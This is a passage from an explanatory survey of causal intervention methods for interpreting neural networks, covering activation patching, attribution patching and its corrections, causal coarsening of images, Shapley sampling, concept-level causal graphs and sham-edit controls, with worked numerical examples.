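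This figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at less than unit length. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the result worse, but rescaling brings the output back to 5. It does the same for the direction that combines h₁ and h₂, so both directions pass the rescaled test, and the test still doesn't distinguish between them in this network.

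Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any answers. For instance, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the measure. But GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, so a 46.7% fall in the measure lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

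The two groups agree that these cases will be common. Wu and colleagues see them as discoveries about how a network represents information, not as illusions. That is reasonable if the question is what a network could be made to do. The −8% for the whole MLP layer is more informative for explaining an ordinary prediction, because it shows that the layer does not pass on the order of the names in a way that produces the learned direction's effect.

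Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general test. They prove that if an analyst splits a patch into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, replacing all three hidden values raises the output by 4. Patching h₃ alone contributes 4, patching the sum of h₁ and h₂ contributes 4, and patching their difference contributes −4. Training that rewards a large effect can select a part that raises the output and leave out the part that cancels it. Patching the single direction with the largest effect raises the output by about 8.3, about twice as much as replacing all three values.

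They tested this in 14 language models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as changing the input. DAS with a common training objective had a larger effect than changing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed the objective to match the effect of changing the input, the median difference between the two effects was 3%. Inside six small models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

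A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a learned direction isolates a feature more cleanly. This is true even of the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as real, where patching has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream. Analysts who report the effect of patching a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

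### Activations that natural inputs do not produce

Setting h₂ to 2 in the toy network creates an activation that no input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. Even combining parts of two natural activations can create an unnatural one. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They also found that three widely used methods, including DAS, produced patched activations that differed from natural ones. This resembles the problem with filling in input features from their marginal distribution, which can produce licence holders under 16.

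Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim. The unnatural part cannot affect a conclusion about the output if the later layers do not use it, but it does matter if it switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive.

Grant and colleagues construct a network with three units that are active only when their input is positive. The network outputs class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. To change the output from B to A, an analyst adds the difference between the two classes' average activations to the activations of a B input. This appears to succeed, because the output changes to A for both kinds of B input, but for one kind only the third unit is active, which is not how the network classifies natural A inputs.

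Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, no natural input produces a third class, C, unless a context signal exceeds 1.25. After the patch, a signal above 0.75 is enough. An analyst who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this effect.

Their remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while learning a direction. For each patch, they average the activations on natural inputs that have the intended combination of values, then penalise the distance between this average and the patched activation. In the Stanford example, the patch is meant to combine an intermediate sum of 9 with a third number of 5, so the analyst could average over inputs such as [4, 5, 5] and [2, 7, 5].

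Adding a small penalty made patched activations in a language model with 7 billion parameters more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The learned directions also worked better on classes not used to train them.

Grant and colleagues stress that smaller distances reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but do not eliminate it. An average of natural activations can also be misleading. In their three-unit network, the average of the two natural A activations activates no unit, so the network classifies it as B. The method also needs natural examples of each combination of properties, which may not exist if two properties always occur together.

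### What a null result supports

An intervention that has no effect is easy to overinterpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a careful example. Eftekharizadeh edited multiple-choice questions by adding a sentence in which a domain expert endorses a wrong option. This made three language models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. An explanation might still draw on the expert's opinion without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for this influence inside the models.

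The models had to explain the wrong answer in every run, so an intervention could affect only the explanation. Eftekharizadeh used the activations at the end of the original question to predict, almost perfectly (R² of 0.94 to 0.97), which option the expert had endorsed. Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction that carried this information and measured how much the model's predictions for the first word of the explanation changed. On this scale, 1 is the change caused by having the expert endorse a different wrong option.

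For Qwen3-1.7B, erasing one direction, at one position in one layer, had no detectable effect on the prediction of one word (0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030). The explanation could still have used the expert's opinion, because the information might be encoded nonlinearly or take another route. The expert's sentence was also still in the prompt, where later layers could access it directly. Eftekharizadeh therefore describes the use of the expert's opinion as "not established".

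The largest effect, 0.0028 in Llama-3.2-3B, was clearly different from zero. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of it, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed. The study again treats the claim as not established rather than false.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the study's test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the information instead of erasing it. The effect was only 0.00047, and the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as one control edit and twelve times as much as the other, so the size of the edit could explain the difference. Replacing the information also made the expert disagree with the answer that the model had to explain. Even if the edits had been the same size, the test would not have shown whether the new information or the disagreement caused the effect.

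## Choosing interventions when most cannot be run

Eftekharizadeh's null result for Qwen3-1.7B covered a single direction. Testing every place where the model could use the expert's opinion, alone and in combination, would take a vast number of runs. The same is true of testing every combination of pixels, input features or concepts.

| What an analyst could set | Number of interventions |
|---|---|
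| Every pixel of a 10 × 10 black-and-white image | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Any subset of 20 input features | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Any subset of 30 input features | 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion |
| Any one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small | 144 |
| Any two of those heads | 10,296 |
| Any combination of ten yes-or-no concepts | 1,024 |

At a billion runs per second, the first row would take about 40 trillion years. The last row needs far fewer runs because there are fewer concepts than pixels. But concepts are harder to set, since every combination needs its own edited version of each image or text, and someone has to check the edits.

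Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, call the list of possible interventions on a scene "long and complex" and consider only the removal of one object. In their example of a car crossing a bridge over a river, removing the car leaves the bridge and the river unchanged. Removing the bridge leaves the car floating in the air, so the analyst has to decide whether to remove the car too.

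### One experiment per group of images

Recorded data can show which experiments would be redundant. Chalupka and colleagues prove this in their Causal Coarsening Theorem, which concerns a response T to an image, such as whether a person presses a button. In their example of the horizontal and vertical bars, suppose that

P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3H + 0.5B,

where B is 1 if there is a horizontal bar, and H, the hidden cause of the vertical bar, is a fair coin. In the recorded data, a vertical bar reveals that H is 1. If an experimenter draws the image, the vertical bar reveals nothing about H, which is still 1 half of the time and adds 0.15 on average.

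| Bars in the image | Probability of the response in recorded data | Probability when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The position of the bars and any stray pixels make no difference, so all 2¹⁰⁰ images fall into four groups. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate P(T | image) from recorded data and group the images that have the same value.
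2. Choose one image from each group and show it repeatedly to estimate P(T | do(image)).
3. Assign that result to the whole group, and merge groups with the same result.

Four experiments are enough here. They leave two causal classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

The procedure relies on all images in an observational group having the same causal effect. The theorem guarantees this for almost all models that could have produced the grouping. One exception is the model with both weights changed to 0.4. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then both have an observed probability of 0.5, so they form one group, but their causal probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. An experimenter who tests one image from this group will assign the wrong effect to about half of the group's images, with no sign of the error.

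Chalupka and colleagues prove that such coincidences have zero volume in the space of possible models, much as two numbers drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal. Kinney and Watson (*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, 2020) note that this result matters only if one accepts volume as a measure of how likely a model is. Someone who builds a system with round or equal weights does not draw those weights at random from a continuous range.

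Near-coincidences are a bigger practical problem than exact ones because they have nonzero volume. If the weights were 0.40 and 0.41, the two groups would have observed probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51. An analyst would need about 20,000 observations of each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. Since the same 100 pixel values will rarely recur, the analyst first needs a model that estimates P(T | image) for images seen once or never.

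The opposite problem is having too many groups. Kinney and Watson give an invented example in which smokers of one brand have a 69.8% chance of dying between the ages of 70 and 90, and smokers of other brands a 70.2% chance. The definition puts the brands in separate groups, although the difference hardly matters. When the method groups effects as well as causes, it also puts death before 50 together with death after 90, because each kind of smoking makes the two equally likely. Kinney and Watson propose grouping values by how useful the distinction is for a decision. If every image had a slightly different P(T | image), the theorem would save no experiments unless the analyst chose a tolerance.

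### What the experiments cost in practice

Chalupka and colleagues tested the procedure on computer-generated images of bars with some random noise. After the coarsening step, they trained a small network to predict an image's causal class. To manipulate an image, they searched for the most similar one that the network placed in the other class. If the network had learned the true cause, this search would add or remove a horizontal bar.

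In the first round, almost 40% of the manipulations failed to change the causal class. Chalupka and colleagues determined the true effect of each manipulated image, added the results to the training data and retrained the network. After 20 rounds, about 6% failed. This improvement came from the further experiments, so the 40% better reflects what coarsening achieved alone. One experiment per group gives correct labels for the recorded images, but a network trained on them can still misclassify the unusual images that a search produces.

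They also ran the search on handwritten digits, with people's judgements as the response. Each round produced 10,000 manipulated images, and five people labelled each one, so each round required 50,000 judgements. Even with grouping, an analyst who wants a method that can manipulate any image still needs many experiments.

The theorem also helps less with a network's own output than with a person's response. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that when a prediction depends on the image alone, the observational and causal groups are identical, so there is nothing to merge. The theorem would be useful again if a deployed system also received information the analyst could not see, such as where a photograph was taken.

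Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extend the theorem to responses with many parts. They simulate 100 neurons, half of which react to images. A horizontal bar triggers a joint pulse and a vertical bar triggers a rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The method groups both images and responses, putting two responses together if each image makes them equally likely. It therefore ignores a second rhythm, unrelated to the images, in the other half of the neurons.

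The simulation also shows why the choice of groups matters. Suppose an experimenter groups images by whether they contain a vertical bar and tests one image from each group for the pulse. The difference between the two results could be 0.8, 0 or −0.8, depending on which of the images also contain a horizontal bar. This is called an ambiguous manipulation. One image can represent a group only if all the images in the group have the same effect on the response.

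### Sampling subsets of features

For input features, analysts can often run a random sample of interventions instead of all of them. A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, and 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a sample of orders is enough to estimate it. The analyst draws an order at random, adds the features one by one, records how much each changes the average output, and repeats this m times.

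Each order requires 21 evaluations and gives one contribution for every feature. If a feature's contribution has a standard deviation of σ across orders, its Shapley value estimated from m orders has a standard error of σ/√m. With σ = 0.1, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.01 and require 2,100 evaluations, while evaluating all subsets requires more than a million. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Software often also draws the replacement values for the missing features at random, which adds noise but no bias.

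Drawing each feature order together with its reverse can help. If features interact only two at a time, averaging over the two orders gives the exact Shapley values, because each feature comes after any other in exactly one of them. If three or more features interact at once, the average is only an estimate.

The sampling scheme also affects which interactions the analyst detects. Suppose a feature changes the output only when nine particular features are already present. If the analyst adds features in a random order, this feature comes after all nine one time in ten. If the analyst instead includes each feature by a coin toss, all nine are present in only one of 512 draws on average. The two schemes weight the subsets differently, so they estimate different quantities unless the analyst corrects for the weights.

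Images have too many pixels for either scheme to treat each one separately. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so analysts usually group neighbouring pixels into patches, or superpixels. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one image and reports which superpixels count for or against a class. Grouping pixels reduces the number of features but also limits what an explanation can express. When Sani and colleagues applied LIME to a network that classifies birds, LIME highlighted parts of the bird's body but could not show whether the network used a wing's shape or its pattern, because both occupy the same pixels.

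### Estimating patches from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component and each prompt. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all single patches from one backward pass. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of a component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make. The true and estimated effects are

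true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a), estimate = ∇M(a) · δ.

The estimate extends the slope of M at the original value of a in a straight line. For example, if M(a) = a − a²/4 and the patch raises a from 0 to 2, the estimate is 2 because the slope at 0 is 1, but the true effect is 1.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak match, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects. This factor is rough, because random errors in the estimates would also flatten the line. For the connection with the largest estimate, they moved the activation gradually towards its patched value and found a curve that levels off, as in the example above.

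Estimates can also be far too small. This is worse for an analyst who uses them to decide what to test, because important components may be left out. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two causes in *AtP*. One is saturated attention. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions and gives the first a weight of 0.9975 because its score is 6 higher than the second's. A patch that makes the first score 6 lower than the second reduces the weight to 0.0025. But near 0.9975 the weight barely changes with the score, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. They correct this by recomputing the attention weights instead of extrapolating them from the gradient.

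The other cause is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, its total effect is 1. A 25% error in the estimate for the later layers can turn −4 into −5, which makes the estimated total zero. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time, and combine the results. Both remedies reduced the number of important components that the estimates missed, though recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement.

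Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which rarely respond linearly. They add the second-order Taylor term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the small example, this term is −1 and corrects the estimate exactly. For larger changes, they divide the patch into five steps and correct each one.

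The table gives the average error for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the facts task, the model completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
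| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. For Pythia, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. Large errors remain on the facts task with every method, perhaps because the patches came from prompts with a random word inserted, which can change activations a lot.

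Such errors can change which components an analyst studies. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. The correction moves it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and treat a large ratio as a warning. The ratio for this head was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were that wrong.

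Whether the correction saves compute is less clear. By Zhang and Wang's count, it takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, or ten with five steps. Patching the head exactly takes one forward pass, which usually takes less compute than a backward pass. They also had to patch the components exactly to calculate the errors in the table. Patching a component that looks unreliable may be the simplest remedy.

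### Learning from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches to measure the errors in gradient estimates. Within a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components, chosen to cover both large and small estimates, and adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

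Suppose the sampled errors are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.9. The median is −0.2, which is close to the error for most components, but the single outlier raises the average to 0.02. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, the method's average error was 17–26% lower than that of patching only the largest estimates for the same running time. This useful but modest gain depends on the errors clustering around a value other than zero. Otherwise, the sample uses up patches that could have gone to the largest estimates.

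The gain is larger for a component's average effect over many prompts, because the same component tends to have a similar error each time. Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads exactly on some prompts, calculated the average error of each head's gradient estimate, and used it to correct the averages for new prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% on factual completion without any exact patches on the new prompts. Using the average of the exact measurements as the estimate instead was 6 to 15 times worse, presumably because a head's effect varies more from prompt to prompt than its gradient error does. They project that the correction saves more computation than it uses after a few thousand prompts, so it suits large surveys better than the study of a single answer.

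An analyst who uses such a correction needs to choose the calibration prompts at random. If the calibration set includes only prompts on which a head had a large estimate, the average error will be unrepresentative and the correction can make the estimates less accurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not apply the correction when they have measured only prompts selected this way.

### Joint changes and single effects

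All of these estimates are for patching one component at a time, and their sum does not give the effect of patching several together. Suppose a network can recognise a bicycle from either wheel alone. Removing one wheel has no effect on the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.9. In Zhang and Wang's expansion, each pair of components i and j contributes a further term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, so measuring all these terms would again require too many interventions to run.

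One might hope to save runs in the other direction, by changing several things at once and working out the single effects afterwards. Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions*, prove that this is not possible in general. Their counterexample consists of two causal models with a hidden variable U, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

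- Model A: X₁ = U, X₂ = X₁ + U, Y = X₁X₂ + U.
- Model B: X₁ = U, X₂ = 2X₁, Y = X₁X₂ + U.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | X₂ = 2X₁, Y = 2X₁² + X₁ | X₂ = 2X₁, Y = 2X₁² + X₁ |
| Mean of Y after setting both X₁ and X₂ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| Mean of Y after setting only X₁ | x₁² | 2x₁² |

If X₁ is set to 3, the mean of Y is 9 in model A and 18 in model B. In both models, X₂ rises by two whenever X₁ rises by one. In model B, X₁ causes all of that rise, while in model A it causes half and U causes the other half. Setting both X₁ and X₂ cuts the arrow between them, so no number of joint experiments can measure its strength.

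Setting only X₂ gives the same result in both models, because nothing in either model depends on X₂ except Y. Jeunen and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of setting only the later variable can be calculated from recorded data and joint interventions, if the noise in each equation is additive and normally distributed and any measured background variables are independent of the hidden causes. If, in addition, none of the variables being set affects another, the effect of setting each one alone can be calculated too. In a simulation with four such variables, they used recorded data and experiments on three pairs to predict the outcome of all 16 possible sets of interventions. With enough data, the predictions were almost as accurate as the noise allowed.

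The choice of interventions for explaining a network therefore depends mainly on whether the things being set affect one another. Pixels do not affect one another, so an analyst can calculate the effect of setting one input from interventions that set several inputs together, by averaging over the recorded values of the others. This requires results for many values of the other inputs, so removing two features together once is not enough. Components in successive layers do affect one another, so an analyst who has only patched an early and a late component together cannot infer what the early one does alone, and needs to patch it separately.

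### Inferring the direction of cause from images

Sometimes an analyst cannot run any interventions, for instance when only stored images and predictions are available. Causal conclusions then depend on assumptions about how causal relationships affect patterns in the data.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues look for traces of causal direction in the shape of a scatterplot. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Y spreads over a range of the same width for every value of X, but X varies widely when Y is near 1 and hardly at all when Y is near 0 or 2. The noise is therefore independent of the supposed cause only in the true direction, from X to Y. This trace would be absent if X and the noise were both normally distributed.

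The researchers trained a network to recognise the traces of causal direction instead of listing them all. The training data were artificial scatterplots, generated from random curves and noise, with a known direction of cause. The network correctly identified the direction for 79% of 100 real pairs of variables, compared with 75% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing.

They applied it to photographs containing any of 20 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. An image network computed 512 feature scores for each photograph, and a classifier computed a score for each kind of object. For every feature and object, the direction network used a scatterplot of their scores to predict whether the feature was more likely to cause the object's presence or to result from it. For example, a road might be a cause of a car's presence, and a wheel might be an effect of it.

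No one knows which of these features are really causes and which are effects, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. Effects of an object's presence are often parts of the object, so they should lie inside its outline. The researchers blacked out the object in each photograph and measured how much each feature score changed. In all 20 classes, the 1% of features most strongly classified as effects changed more than the 1% most strongly classified as causes. With the top 20%, this held for 16 of the 20 classes. Ordinary correlations did not produce the same pattern.

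Lopez-Paz and colleagues calculated that the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance is about one in a million. That calculation treats the classes as independent, but they share the same features and many of the same photographs, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. They found no consistent pattern for features of the background. In preliminary tests on pairs of objects, the strongest results included "television causes chair" and "dining table causes plant", which are hard to accept as claims about what would vanish if someone removed the television or the table.

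The method assumes that one variable causes the other and that no confounder explains the correlation. In the street photographs, the bicycle affects both the car and the score, so it would be wrong to conclude either that the car causes the score or that the score causes the car. The results are also about roads, cars and wheels in the world. They do not show which features the classifier uses, since it calculates its scores for "car" and "wheel" from the same pixels and neither score produces the other.

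### Learning a causal graph of concepts and predictions

The method of Sani and colleagues does concern the predictions, and it allows for confounders. It needs a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts, together with the network's prediction for each image. It does not need access to the network itself. An algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference) tests which variables are independent, both on their own and within groups that share values of other variables. It then draws a graph with three main kinds of link between a concept and the prediction:

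- Concept → prediction: the concept is a cause of the prediction.
- Concept ↔ prediction: a hidden common cause links them, and the concept is not a cause.
- Concept ∘→ prediction: the concept may be a cause, but the data do not rule out a hidden common cause.

The analyst tells the algorithm in advance that the prediction cannot affect what is in the image.

To test the method, Sani and colleagues generated images with circles, triangles, vertical bars and horizontal bars. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar. Circles and horizontal bars both made triangles more likely, so triangles were correlated with the prediction. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the list of concepts, as an analyst might do by mistake.

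FCI still found that triangles were not a cause. Circles were correlated with triangles but independent of the prediction. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would also be correlated with the prediction, through the triangles. Something else must therefore link triangles to the prediction, and because the prediction cannot cause triangles, that link must be a hidden common cause. The algorithm marked vertical bars as a possible cause. The result is useful because it rules out triangles and shows that the list is missing an important concept.

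Sani and colleagues also applied the method to two networks trained on real images. They repeated the analysis on random resamples of each dataset to see how stable the results were.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 240 |
| Classes | 9 groups of species | Pneumonia or not |
| Labelled concepts | 26 | 7 |
| Network's accuracy | 86.57% | 74.55% |
| Resamples | 50 | 100 |
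| Most stable possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lungs) |

The bird result separates wing shape and wing pattern from wing colour, which a map of important pixels could not do. But nobody knows the true causes for either network, so these results are plausible but unconfirmed.

The X-ray result is also weakened by how the researchers chose the images. The 120 images without pneumonia came from reports with no findings, so all seven concepts were absent from all of them. An effusion, for example, occurs in this dataset only together with pneumonia. This selection creates part of the correlation between the findings and the prediction, and the researchers' analysis allows for hidden common causes but not for this kind of selection. A network that detected pneumonia by some other sign could produce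 a similar correlation.

FCI also assumes faithfulness, which means that any independence in the data reflects a missing causal link. The network that compares two coin flips violates this assumption because each flip on its own is independent of the output, so FCI would remove both links. FCI also fails if one concept fully determines another. If the data contain few independences, it may mark most links as possible causes, leaving the analyst with little more than a list of correlations.

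Such a list can still help an analyst choose which interventions to run. In the bird example, the analyst could begin by editing the wings in a few dozen photographs instead of testing all 26 concepts. Even one edit can be informative if it targets the right concept. Sani and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the skin to a light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, unless something else about the recolouring caused the change.

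## Checking that the intended change caused the effect

Recolouring the skin of a hand in a photograph also changes the photograph's brightness and the contrast between the hand and the thermometer. Either of these changes could have turned Google's label from "gun" to "monocular". AlRegib and Prabhushankar cite such ambiguity as a reason not to alter the data, but analysts can often reduce the ambiguity by comparing an edit with others that share only some of its changes.

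A side effect of an intervention is any change it makes other than the intended change and the consequences of that change. If an analyst wants the total effect of night on a score, the headlights that drivers switch on after dark count toward that effect, but a blur that the editing software adds while darkening the picture is a side effect.

### Properties that share pixels or words

In most causal graphs, the variables are separate things, such as smoking and lung cancer, but two properties of an image can depend on the same pixels. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of average brightness and the presence of a shape. They therefore distinguish changing an image, which is always possible, from intervening on one of its properties. Suppose an image i has properties C(i) = c and S(i) = s. To carry out do(C = c′), the analyst has to replace i with an image i′ for which C(i′) = c′ and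 S(i′) = s.

Sometimes no such image exists. Take a 10 × 10 black-and-white image, and let C be whether it contains a horizontal bar (a complete black row) and S the number of black pixels. If the image has 20 black pixels and one bar, the analyst can remove the bar by moving one of its pixels to another row. But an image with fewer than 10 black pixels cannot contain a bar, and one with more than 90 must contain one. The effect of a bar with S held fixed is undefined for these images, so the analyst must exclude them from the estimand.

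Chalupka and colleagues expect physical constraints to restrict most other interventions even more than interventions on images. Their rule requires the analyst to preserve only S, the further information that helps to predict the response, rather than everything about an image. But an analyst who knew which other properties affect a trained network's output would already know much of the explanation.

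A small edit can change more than the intended feature. Chalupka and colleagues note that their search for the most similar image with the desired value of C does not check whether S has stayed the same. In the bar example, moving a black pixel changes two pixels, while turning it white changes only one, so the closest image without a bar is slightly brighter than the original.

Properties of a text can share words in the same way. "The waiter slammed down our cold soup" criticizes both the service and the food. An editor who deletes the sentence to remove the criticism of the service also removes the criticism of the food.

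### Fat-hand interventions

Some interventions change several variables because the tool is too coarse to change only one. In *Learning Optimal Interventions*, Mueller, Reshef and colleagues (2017) call these "fat hand" settings, a term from earlier work. In one of their examples, a model represents an article by its word count and its polarity, meaning how positive the wording is. Adding positive adjectives raises the polarity but also makes the article longer. Replacing words with more positive ones raises the polarity without changing the length.

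When an edit meant to lower a text's polarity also makes it longer, the extra length matters if it too affects the outcome. Mueller and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 articles from the news site Mashable to predict how widely people would share them, then used it to suggest improvements. For business articles, the suggestions tended to be a lower polarity and a higher word count. An editor who added a few paragraphs of criticism would make both changes at once, and could not tell from a rise in sharing which one had helped.

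Side effects do not always bias the result. Mueller and colleagues study interventions that set some variables and also change others that depend on them. They prove that the average effect on the outcome is the same as for a perfectly precise intervention if each direct cause of the outcome is either set by the intervention or unaffected by it. By the same reasoning, extra words do not bias the result if the network's score does not depend on length or on anything else the extra words change. An analyst can test part of this condition by changing only the length.

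### Different ways to carry out one do(C = c)

The expression do(C = c) specifies a value for C but not how to produce it. Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, discuss the effect of obesity at age 20 on the risk of cancer by age 50. A trial could keep teenagers lean through 45 minutes of exercise a day, 72 minutes a day or a healthy diet. These methods all have the same effect on cancer risk if they affect it only through obesity, but not if exercise also reduces the risk directly.

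A linear model shows what each version measures. Let X be obesity, W a habit that affects it and Y the risk of cancer, with

Y = αW + βX + noise.

If changing the habit from w₀ to w₁ changes X from 0 to 1, the risk changes by β + α(w₁ − w₀). Only β is the effect of do(X = 1) compared with do(X = 0). The term α(w₁ − w₀) is the direct effect of the habit and depends on the version. If the model also contains an interaction, γWX, the part of the effect that passes through obesity is β + γw₁, which also depends on the version.

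Etievant and Viallon conclude that such a trial would measure the effect of the habit and only partly capture the effect of obesity. Similarly, an analyst who paints cars out of photographs measures the effect of painting them out.

Versions can also differ because a property has several parts. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) treat total cholesterol as the sum of LDL and HDL. In their model, one more unit of LDL raises a measure of heart disease by 2, and one more unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Raising total cholesterol by one unit can therefore raise the measure by 2, lower it by 1 or, if the increase is split equally between them, raise it by 0.5. "Contains a car" is also broad, since both a parked van and a passing sports car would set it to "present".

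### Subtracting the effect of the edit

In an invented example, a network gives a set of street photographs an average score of 0.80 for "city centre". An analyst paints out the car in each photograph, and the average falls by 0.20, to 0.60. To find out how much of this drop comes from the repainting, the analyst goes back to the originals and repaints an equal area without removing the car. This time the average falls by 0.15, to 0.65. The second edit is a sham edit, which imitates the real one but leaves out the intended change.

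| | No repainting | Repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| No car | not measured | 0.60 |

Subtracting one drop from the other leaves 0.05. If the two kinds of repainting are equivalent, this is the effect of the car in repainted photographs, 0.65 − 0.60. The analyst wants to know its effect in ordinary photographs, which depends on the missing score. The 0.05 may be credited to the car in ordinary photographs if:

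- both edits have the same side effects, for instance because the analyst used the same tool and covered equally important parts of the scene;
- the sham edit leaves the car as easy for the network to recognise as before;
- repainting lowers the score by the same amount whether or not there is a car;
- the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The last condition is hard to meet because 0.05 is a small difference between two larger effects. If each effect has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.028, and 0.05 is less than twice that. Making both edits to the same photographs usually reduces the standard error of the difference, because much of the variation between scenes cancels out.

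The third condition rules out an interaction between the car and the repainting. Several values of the missing score would fit the same measurements:

| Missing score | Effect of the car in ordinary photographs | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.05 | The car and the repainting have separate effects |
| 0.80 | 0 | The network uses the car only when repainting has spoiled other evidence |
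| 0.60 | 0.20 | Repainting matters only because it makes the car harder to recognise |

In the second and third rows, the subtraction gives the wrong answer, and the error can be as large as the whole effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small network in which two internal nodes, A and B, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose the input is 1, the real edit switches off both nodes, and the sham switches off only B. The real edit lowers the output by 1 and the sham by 0, so the subtraction gives A an effect of 1, even though switching off A alone would not change the output.

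Whether two effects add up also depends on the scale. If the effects of the car and the repainting add up in log-odds instead of probabilities, the missing score is about 0.76, and the car's effect in ordinary photographs is 0.04 instead of 0.05. The difference between the two scales would be larger for scores near 0 or 1. An analyst should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

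One way to look for an interaction is to repaint equal areas in similar photographs that never contained a car. In the three rows of the table, this would lower the score by 0.15, 0.20 and 0 respectively. A drop close to 0.15 would support the subtraction if the two sets of scenes are comparable.

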